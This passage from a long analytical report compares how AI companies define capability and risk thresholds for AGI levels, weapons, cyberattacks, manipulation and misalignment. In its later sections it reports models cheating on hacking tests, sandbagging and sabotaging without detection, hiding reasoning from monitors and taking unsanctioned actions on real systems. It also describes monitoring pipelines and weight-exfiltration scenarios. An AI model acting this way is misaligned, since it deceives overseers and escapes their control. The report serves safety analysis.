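Misalignment and concentration of power each appear once in this table, both at Autonomy Level 5. Misuse has no entry of its own, although targeted manipulation, listed at Level 2, would often count as misuse.

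Morris and colleagues list misalignment as a risk in the last row, which makes sense because nobody is watching a fully autonomous system to catch its mistakes. But they also write that a Level 5 agent can act in an aligned way without constant oversight and knows when to consult humans. Taken literally, this means an agent with bad aims would not qualify for Level 5. They presumably mean that people will give full autonomy to systems they believe to be aligned, and that those people may be wrong.

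Morris and colleagues don't explain why they put concentration of power in the same row. One possible reason is that a ruler needs soldiers and officials until AI systems can work without them. Because the two dangers share a row, reaching Autonomy Level 5 would not show which to work on first.

### How the risks change with performance

The paper also briefly discusses risk at each level of performance. For narrow AI and for general systems below Expert AGI, Morris and colleagues expect most risk to come from human actions, including misuse. At Expert AGI, they expect economic disruption as AI becomes able to replace workers in more and more industries. Some earlier risks should shrink then, because an Expert system makes fewer errors than a Competent one.

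"Levels of AGI" suggests that extreme risks, including threats to human survival, are most likely to emerge with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. A system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal. A superintelligence might also have skills that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, so human performance would give little idea of what to guard against.

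The danger to international stability depends on how fast AI moves through the levels. Morris and colleagues worry that it could advance faster than regulation or diplomacy can follow, and that the first nation with a superintelligence might gain a military advantage. Although the levels crossed would be the same, a climb from Competent AGI to superintelligence would probably be far more destabilising if it took one year than if it took thirty.

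The passage gives a rough order of stages, with misuse first, then economic disruption, then misalignment. None of the company frameworks offers anything comparable. The order is a conjecture, though, and Morris and colleagues call for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level. It may also be a poor guide to priorities. A terrorist would get more help from an Expert system than from a Competent one, so the risk of misuse could keep growing even as it becomes a smaller share of the total.

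### One model as a chat tool and as an agent

More capable models "unlock" higher levels of autonomy, but people still choose which level to use, according to Morris and colleagues, who compare this with driving. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people may switch the system off to teach a learner, to take a driving test or because bad weather has stopped the sensors working.

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, is a good test of this argument because people can use it in very different ways. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that OpenAI promoted the model's ability to operate a user's computer.

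An engineer who asks Astra whether some code contains a security flaw, then decides what to do about the answer, is using it as a consultant, at Autonomy Level 2. If the engineer then connects the same model to the company's servers and leaves it to keep them secure unsupervised, Astra is an agent, at Level 5.

The weights are the same in both cases, but the danger is different. A bad suggestion in the chat window does no harm until the engineer acts on it, which leaves time to check it. The agent may have changed the servers before anyone reads its reasoning, so a misaligned aim can lead directly to damage. OpenAI likewise says Astra can find and exploit flaws "with the right tools and access".

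The example supports the argument that capability alone doesn't determine the risk. It also shows why misalignment might arrive earlier than the autonomy table suggests. Morris and colleagues consider full autonomy likely with Exceptional AGI or better, but they mean successful deployment and adoption. A careless engineer could still leave a much weaker model in charge of the servers. The consultant poses a risk too, because a criminal could ask it about the same flaw.

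The two scales are also not fully independent. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way. Under that approach, connecting Astra to new tools may raise its performance level as well as its autonomy. Burnell and colleagues admit that this is a little like concluding that people become more intelligent when handed a calculator.

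### Which tasks, and which humans?

Morris and colleagues did not propose a test for their levels. They left open which tasks a test should include, whether a system must pass any particular task to count as general, and what share of the tasks it must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual humans are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

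The share of tests that a level requires can change the result a lot. Suppose a system takes ten tests. It scores at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on four, between the 90th and 99th on three, between the 50th and 90th on two, and below the median on one. If a level requires half the tests, the system is an Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile on seven. If a level requires nine of the ten, the system is only Competent. If a level requires all ten, the system is Emerging.

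The choice of comparison group matters just as much. The 2023 taxonomy compares a system with people who have the relevant skill, whereas Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A model that programs as well as the median programmer is Competent under the 2023 taxonomy, but it might rank in the top few percent of the representative sample because most adults can't program.

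The top level is especially hard to establish, because no practical sample will include the best person in the world at every task. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate, and they use the 99th percentile as a more workable upper benchmark. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to using humans as the standard at all, because they doubt that humans are truly general.

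### Superhuman at mathematics, weaker elsewhere

Even with an agreed set of tasks and people, a single level is a poor description of a system whose abilities are very uneven. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure it by counting how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average on each task:

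z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the standard deviation of human scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so its z-score was 1.99. On a test of visual puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, for a z-score of −1.02.

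If human scores follow a normal distribution, the model was in roughly the top 3% at mathematics and the bottom 16% at the puzzles. On the 2023 scale, that is Expert performance on one test and Emerging on the other. (The comparison groups differ too: the paper treats the mathematics baseline as expert humans and the puzzle baseline as humans in general.)

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores. With only two tests, it is half the gap between the scores, or 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 in puzzle-solving, which reduced the index to 0.91. Its mathematics was still Expert, just short of Exceptional, but its puzzle-solving had risen to Competent.

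On these two tests, the model's overall level would have gone from Emerging to Competent almost entirely because it got better at visual puzzles. Morris, Altman and colleagues describe the AGI level as a "floor" of general capability, with spikes of greater ability above it. The floor rises when a system's weakest skills improve, and those skills may have little to do with weapons or hacking. The company frameworks set thresholds for the spikes. A model could therefore cross one of these thresholds without changing its AGI level, or move up an AGI level without getting nearer to any of them.

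By late 2026 the spike in mathematics had grown much larger. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on AI in mathematics, recalls a joke from July 2025 that AI was about as good as the twelve-year-old Terence Tao, who won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a child. The joke was out of date within 16 months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems.

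Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series as the visual puzzles that were difficult for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that weakness may no longer be a useful example. Testers would need to know how Astra does at everything else to determine its overall level. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition, launched by Google, to fill them. Without such tests, a near-perfect mathematics score is compatible with several AGI levels.

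Percentiles also stop being informative once a system has passed every human. The jaggedness method has a similar ceiling because it caps z-scores at a value such as 3, which about one person in 740 would reach. A model far better than the best living mathematician would get the same score as that one person in 740. The cap keeps extreme results from distorting the index, but it hides how far a dangerous capability extends beyond it.

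### From a level to a profile

Google DeepMind's later work relies less on a single grade. Burnell and colleagues divide intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give an AI system and a sample of humans the same unpublished tasks in each faculty, then calculate the percentage of those humans the system outperforms. The system would receive a profile of ten scores, which could show, for example, that it is strong at reasoning but poor at learning. The profiles they published describe hypothetical systems.

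The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, similarly recommends that providers of commercial AI report performance by category of task, so that each organisation can give more weight to the tasks it cares about. A safety researcher could likewise give more weight to the skills that matter for a particular danger.

A profile of abilities is less useful for assessing misalignment, which also depends on what a system tends to do. Two systems with identical profiles could differ greatly in how likely they are to deceive their users. Burnell and colleagues call such tendencies "propensities" and leave most of them for future research, though they consider them critical to decisions about deployment.

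The jaggedness paper treats a rise in the general floor as an early warning. Planning a biological attack takes several skills, and a model with a higher floor may be better able to combine them. A higher floor may also make new spikes more likely. A very uneven system might still need people to fill in its gaps, which would make it less likely to escape human control. But a system with superhuman ability in one area and little common sense could cause accidents or be easier to misuse. Morris, Altman and colleagues say that only further research can determine the net effect.

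They also weaken the 2023 paper's ordering of risks, suggesting that a Competent floor combined with the right spikes might produce dangers that the original taxonomy placed at higher levels. A spike in coding, for example, could speed up AI research while the system remained mediocre at much else. If they are right, an observer who waits for Exceptional AGI before worrying about misalignment could wait too long.

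### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI has used a simpler scale internally. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its five stages:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI shared the scale with employees at an all-hands meeting, according to Fortune (2024). Quartz reported that a Reasoner would match a person who had a doctorate but no access to tools, and that an Agent could act for its user over several days. At the time, OpenAI's executives believed the company was at the first stage and close to the second.

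Morris and colleagues put performance and autonomy on separate scales, whereas OpenAI combined them in a single list. A model becomes a Reasoner through better performance and an Agent mostly through greater autonomy. The list works only if the abilities arrive in the expected order. A model that helps to make a mathematical discovery but can't work unsupervised for an afternoon would be an Innovator but not yet an Agent. The definitions also don't mention any risks, so the scale can't be used to tell when one danger might overtake another.

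### Levels that trigger no safeguards

Morris and colleagues listed risks for their levels of AGI but did not require any protective measures when a system reaches a new level. They suggested, however, that an AGI test could include the dangerous capabilities in Anthropic's first policy, which would have linked the levels to specific safeguards.

The launch of Astra shows the difference in practice. The Critical designation required stronger safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His statement created no new duties for OpenAI. Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

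Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, declaring AGI would once have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. That clause appeared to end in April 2026, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Such a clause needs a definition of AGI that both sides can apply, and uneven progress makes one hard to find. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, points out that different definitions of AGI may now be met at very different times. Some serious people say AGI has already arrived, while others think it is a decade or more away.

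OpenAI has since proposed tying safeguards to a single scale. On 30 November 2026, its leaders called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human capability, and to move past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The leaders want to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. Perplexity is much easier to measure than an AGI level, but a single score can't show whether a model has improved at mathematics, hacking or deceiving its overseers.

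## Thresholds for misuse: weapons, cyberattack and manipulation

At least half of the thresholds in each company's framework concern misuse. Most are based on uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with an AI system than without it. To define uplift, a company has to specify who gets the help, what they could do without it and how much harm could follow.

### Chemical and biological weapons

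The current definitions compare as follows:

| Threshold | Who gains the ability | Compared with | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | No baseline given | Serious potential for catastrophe |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
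| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | The tools of 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model does all the work | The tools of about 2021, under OpenAI's general criteria | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Google, TCL | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Significant but not severe |
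| Google, CCL | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Severe |

Anthropic and OpenAI grade misuse mainly by whom a model would help. Their lower thresholds cover nearly the same group, people with a little scientific training who want to make a weapon that already exists. Their upper thresholds cover people with considerable expertise who want to make something new. OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that could make a dangerous biological agent without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

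Expected harm is N × P × h. A model past the lower threshold mainly increases the number of people who might attempt an attack (N) and their chance of success (P). A model past the upper threshold can also increase the harm from each success (h), because society would have few defences against a new agent.

Google's two levels involve the same actor and differ in the scale of harm. Google also includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI studies but does not assign levels to. OpenAI's reasons are that an attacker would still need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that the risk is hard to study because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. A language model mostly supplies knowledge, so its abilities are a better indicator of the danger when knowledge is what the attacker lacks.

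The choice of actor also affects the safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the danger at the lower threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to gain access through a jailbreak than by stealing the weights. Google similarly recommends only moderately strong security at its weapons CCL, because the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it.

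The baselines are less intuitive, because most of them refer to what was available in a past year, such as 2021 or 2023. If each new model helped a novice slightly more than the last, a company that compared every release with the best model already available might never find a significant increase, even if the total increase over five years was large. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it counts all the help AI has added since that year, so a model can cross the threshold while adding very little to what an attacker could get elsewhere.

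### Replacing the rare specialist

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the upper threshold. In March 2025 it added this threshold for models that could substantially improve the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs", and it revised the definition on 26 May 2026.

Under the May definition, a model crosses the threshold if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. With only the AI models of 2023, a well-funded team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. A new model would cross the threshold if it let that team design, test, produce and spread a weapon without the specialist.

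Anthropic's only stated reason for the revision is that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording has the advantage of being more concrete, since it refers to replacing a specialist, whereas substantially improving a programme is a matter of degree. The actor it describes is also less powerful than the state programme of 2025. Anthropic says it wanted to focus on teams that are realistic for actual attackers.

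The definition assumes that expertise is the main barrier, so it would be a poor guide if the main difficulty turned out to be laboratory work or getting materials. It is also of little use for judging the risk from a state that already employs the specialists, because a model that made them twice as productive might be very dangerous without replacing any of them. Nobody can directly test whether a model meets the definition, since the experiment would involve developing a weapon capable of causing a pandemic. Anthropic still has to infer the answer from safer tasks.

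### The activation of ASL-3 protections

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people who have basic training. That threshold then also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of making a weapon. Opus 4 was stronger on tasks about acquiring viruses, and experts who probed it for dangerous behaviour found more to worry about. Some outside testers said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, improved only modestly and did not come close to the threshold.

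Anthropic explained that its policy required the stronger safeguards unless it had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which it could no longer do. The evidence did not show that a science graduate could now make a weapon, and Anthropic ruled out the need for the still stricter ASL-4 safeguards.

Anthropic had also made part of the decision before it had this evidence. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted them ready before they became essential, and it expected to improve them with practice. The activation date therefore depended partly on when Anthropic had a new model to release, so it is weak evidence that the risk of misuse rose in May 2025.

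In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. This offers some support, because two companies with different tests came to expect at about the same time that their models would give novices significant help. But OpenAI's announcement was also a precaution, and it did not show that a novice could make a weapon either.

Anthropic based the safeguards on its account of the attacker, a novice who would need to consult the model repeatedly because making a biological weapon takes a long time and can fail at many points. One leaked answer would be of little use, so Anthropic concentrated on "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections on many different questions.

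Its main defence was a set of separate AI models, called Constitutional Classifiers, that monitored users' prompts and Claude's answers and could block an answer while Claude was producing it. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and harmless uses and generated large numbers of examples from them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and it let vetted organisations apply for exemptions so that legitimate research could continue.

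Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that stored the weights. The weights are very large files, so a thief would need a long time to copy them and would be more likely to get caught.

Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. In its July 2026 policy, the company instead promises to maintain or improve them.

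### Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, OpenAI grades models mainly by how much they can do alone and how well defended their targets are, and less by the attacker's skill. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. The main worry is many more attacks of a familiar kind.

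A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI worries that a single actor with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

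Neither definition specifies who receives the help. OpenAI's separate framework for meeting legal requirements is a little more specific about the lower level, describing substantial uplift to "small organizations". The baseline is again the tools available in about 2021.

Google has one threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Google does not specify the attacker. It acknowledges that states might want to steal such a model, but recommends the same moderate security as for weapons. It argues that automated defences and adaptation by society could limit the damage, so stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. OpenAI's framework is much stricter, requiring a halt to development at the Critical level.

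Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, so skill at hacking alone would not take a model over any threshold in it. Anthropic does not specifically explain this omission in the policy, but writes that it wants the policy to concentrate on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". It defines these as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or a "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deals with other concerns through its usage policy and research. Anthropic may think that cyberattacks would rarely be that severe, though the attacks on military and industrial systems that worry OpenAI could be.

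### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first made real use of its Critical threshold with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. According to the same announcement, the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

When OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September, it reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than Sol while generating much less text, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

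In the expert-led tests, Astra's browser attack ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page. Its operating system attack combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. Whether it can do so in "many" critical systems is more a matter of judgment, since the published examples come from browser software and one operating system. OpenAI also obtained the benchmark results with the special access it gives security professionals, and ordinary users would get more refusals.

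By then OpenAI had already slowed its work with a two-week pause in training. The pause followed the Hugging Face breach, which involved other OpenAI models but not Astra, so the threshold was not the sole cause of the delay. The 7 August finding led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

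The finding also extended OpenAI's monitoring. The company already required monitoring of models at least as capable as Sol during reinforcement learning and during evaluations that involved tools. From 7 August, it had to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools for any purpose.

In the system OpenAI describes, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

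OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. The figure varies a lot between tasks, but it is high enough that a less cautious competitor would save a significant amount of money by not monitoring.

These measures protect against the model itself. OpenAI's threshold is largely about attacks that people could carry out, but before release no customers can misuse the model. The remaining dangers are thieves, malicious employees and the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, similarly divides the safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. During internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors what they do, and it adds protection against misuse when outsiders get access.

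Cyber capability also has an unusually direct connection to misalignment. A model that can break into a well-defended company for a criminal may also be able to escape its developer's isolated test environment, whereas a model with the knowledge to make a pathogen still needs a person or machine to do the laboratory work. OpenAI recognised this difference in 2025 by requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model at High in cybersecurity. For models at High in biology, it required only secure weights and protection against misuse.

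When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it therefore named two routes to severe harm: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. On malicious use, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relies on further safeguards to catch requests the model doesn't refuse. It makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky, and it initially gave the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

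OpenAI has a commercial reason to widen that group. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. Wider access would also help defenders find and repair flaws, so the commercial motive does not necessarily conflict with safety.

On the second route, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release on 3 September, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage,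 without being detected.

OpenAI had to tell Astra to behave this way, so the finding does not show that the model would do so unprompted. But the new monitoring that Astra made necessary relies partly on reading the model's reasoning, and this safeguard became less reliable with Astra.

### Manipulation

Companies disagree most about whether manipulation needs a threshold. Google has one, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it. The change must result in additional expected harm on a severe scale, again compared with a world without generative AI. Google does not specify who would use the model or what would count as a substantial change. It expects this kind of harm to develop more slowly than the others and thinks society can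 defend itself, so it recommends only moderate security for the model's weights.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, arguing that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It supported state laws on identifying the origin of AI-generated content, and it continued to investigate influence operations and forbid the use of its products for political campaigning.

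OpenAI's May 2026 framework for regulators gives election interference as an example of manipulation but defines no tiers for it. In the framework, OpenAI argued that monitoring a model after release may deal with these risks better than testing it beforehand.

The argument is plausible for propaganda. A moderately persuasive model running a million fake accounts could do more damage than a much more persuasive one talking to ten people. Testing the model before release would not reveal how many accounts it will run, but monitoring its use could. The argument is less convincing for a model that gradually wins the trust of one powerful official, because its use might not look unusual. Google's definition covers that case better, but it would be very hard to test, because a realistic experiment would have to change people's beliefs about something important to them.

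### The four tests applied to misuse

The thresholds for weapons and manipulation do well on the first test, whether a threshold identifies the risk, because they clearly concern people using a model to cause harm. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is more ambiguous. An observer who learned in September 2026 that Astra had crossed it had reason to worry about both misuse and misalignment, but could not tell from the designation which risk had grown more.

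Assessors can agree on cyber capability more easily than on weapons capability, because exploits are easier to test than laboratory skills. They haven't yet settled on what to measure for manipulation.

The thresholds that companies can date most precisely may be the least useful indicators of the overall direction of risk. In cybersecurity, the skill that lets an attacker exploit a flaw also lets the software's owner find and repair it, and OpenAI set about reporting the two flaws that Astra had discovered in V8. Whether the danger rises depends on who gets the model first and how quickly others install the repairs. Google notes that defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are difficult to build. A real crossing in biology is therefore more likely to mean a lasting increase in the potential for harm, although it is harder to detect.

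The last test is whether the safeguards act on misuse, as classifiers, refusals and restricted access all do. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the standard that safeguards must meet for High models as "super vague" and finds it unclear what level of assurance against misuse would be enough.

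## Thresholds for misalignment: capability, access and intent

A threshold for misuse only has to measure the skill a model contributes, because the person misusing it supplies the intention. With misalignment, the unwanted aim belongs to the AI system, so its tendencies matter as well as its skill. A weaker model that breaks rules whenever they get in its way may do more harm than a very capable one with no tendency to deceive people.

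Harm from misalignment therefore requires ability, opportunity and a propensity to act badly. A capability level measures only ability.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR, which evaluates AI models, focused on "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an online digest of the report, METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but not to make it highly robust.

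Agents had quickly become more capable. By the digest's figures, they could handle tasks that would take a person two days or more. The evidence about their motives is harder to interpret. METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment, and 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. An agent that cheats is willing to break rules to finish a task, but this does not mean it wants to escape human control.

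The companies created the opportunity by having the agents work on company systems, but it can also arise by accident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, which gave them the opportunity without making them more capable.

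Propensity can vary even when ability and opportunity stay the same. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. The model had the same abilities in all 43 runs, but in 9 of them it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate in this test could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and the rate in ordinary office work could be very different.

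### A threshold that depends on trust

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The systems must also have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

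People decide how heavily to rely on a system and how much access to give it. Suppose a company uses a model to write code in an isolated environment, where an engineer checks every line. The model is moderately good at subterfuge, but it has little chance to sabotage anything important. Over the next six months the engineers get busy and the model does good work, so they let it edit the training code for its successor, choose some of the data and run the safety tests. The company may have crossed the threshold without any change to the model.

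A company could also bring a model back below a threshold that depends on access by removing that access. It can't do this with a threshold for weapons knowledge, because the model still has the knowledge even if the company restricts what it can do.

Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to AI systems inside the major AI companies, where they could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe. A model can therefore cross the threshold through internal deployment alone, and outsiders may know very little about how much the company relies on it. Later, the threshold might apply to systems in government.

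The definition covers what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal", whether someone directed them deliberately or by accident. It doesn't cover whether the systems tend to act badly. This is a sensible trigger, since the developer doesn't have to prove bad intent before taking precautions. But it also means that crossing the threshold is no evidence that the systems are misaligned.

Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. While the danger is only just plausible, the argument can be fairly simple and depend mostly on what the systems can't do. Later it will probably need some combination of restrictions on what the systems can access, monitoring, tests of whether they can commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage users.

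For this threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its systems' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It also expects to meet the industry-wide standard but does not guarantee that it will, because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

The distinction between ability and opportunity also helps explain why it was reasonable for Anthropic to demote autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint in 2024. A model that could set up a copy of itself on a rented server is not much of a threat if it can't get its own weights and shows no sign of trying. The ability is a reason to investigate access and intent, and a checkpoint prompts more tests to do so.

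Anthropic still worries about replication, but now as one step in a longer path to harm. Its 2026 risk assessment includes a scenario in which a model copies its weights out of the company and operates on its own.

### Google: from reasoning to stealth

Google's 2025 framework had two levels for misalignment, both based on instrumental reasoning, which means working out intermediate steps that serve a goal. At Level 1, a model could reason well enough to have what Google called "situational awareness" (the ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting) and "stealth" (the ability to get around basic oversight). Without further safeguards, Google could no longer rule out that such a model would significantly undermine human control. At Level 2, Google could not rule this out even if it monitored the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

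Google suggested automated monitoring of the model's reasoning at Level 1. It proposed no safeguard for Level 2 and wrote that it was still researching the problem. It called the approach "illustrative only" and set no criteria for accepting the risk, so a model could have reached either level without formal consequence.

In April 2026, Google kept the definition of Level 1 almost word for word but renamed it the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. The requirements became stricter, even though the level moved from the CCLs, which are for severe harm, to the TCLs, which are for significant harm. Google must now periodically assess the misalignment risk from any model at this level, including the risk from high-risk internal deployment, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable.

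Google now expects misalignment to become a severe risk at its thresholds for automated AI research. It still considers whether a model could get around its safeguards, but it has not replaced Level 2, which marked the point at which monitoring stops being enough. That point would have been a good candidate for the start of a new stage, because it would have meant that a developer's main defence had failed.

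The definition depends on what Google "cannot rule out", so better evidence about a model's aims could move the model back below the TCL, even if its ability to hide its actions stayed the same.

The phrase also lets Google act without first showing that a model has bad aims. Nobody can yet confidently determine a model's intentions by inspecting it, so a threshold that required proof of bad aims might never be met.

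Google can accept the risk and approve a model at the TCL if the safeguards are good enough, or if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The weakness of the second option is that a model at the TCL is, by definition, good at working out its situation and getting around basic oversight, so it may also be good at passing a test of its intentions. Google would need evidence that is hard for such a model to fake.

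### OpenAI: misalignment by way of hacking

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places most of these concerns, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging, in its research categories. These categories have no High or Critical levels, so a model's skill at sandbagging, however great, cannot by itself require OpenAI to delay the model. OpenAI's tests showed that Astra could deliberately underperform when instructed to without being caught, but this result did not count towards any threshold. OpenAI applied the stronger safeguards because of Astra's cybersecurity designation.

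Hacking skill is a reasonable proxy for the ability to escape a test environment, but not for the ability to commit sabotage that requires no break-in. A model that helps with safety research already has access to the results and could quietly do poor work without exploiting any vulnerability. If models become good at this kind of sabotage before they become good at hacking, OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment will take effect late. As of late 2026, that order looks unlikely because the leading models are so strong at hacking, but a specialised research model could be an exception.

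OpenAI does grade loss of control in its separate framework for regulators. The company evidently thinks levels of this risk can be described, though it has not included them in the framework that governs its own releases.

### From "very low" to "low"

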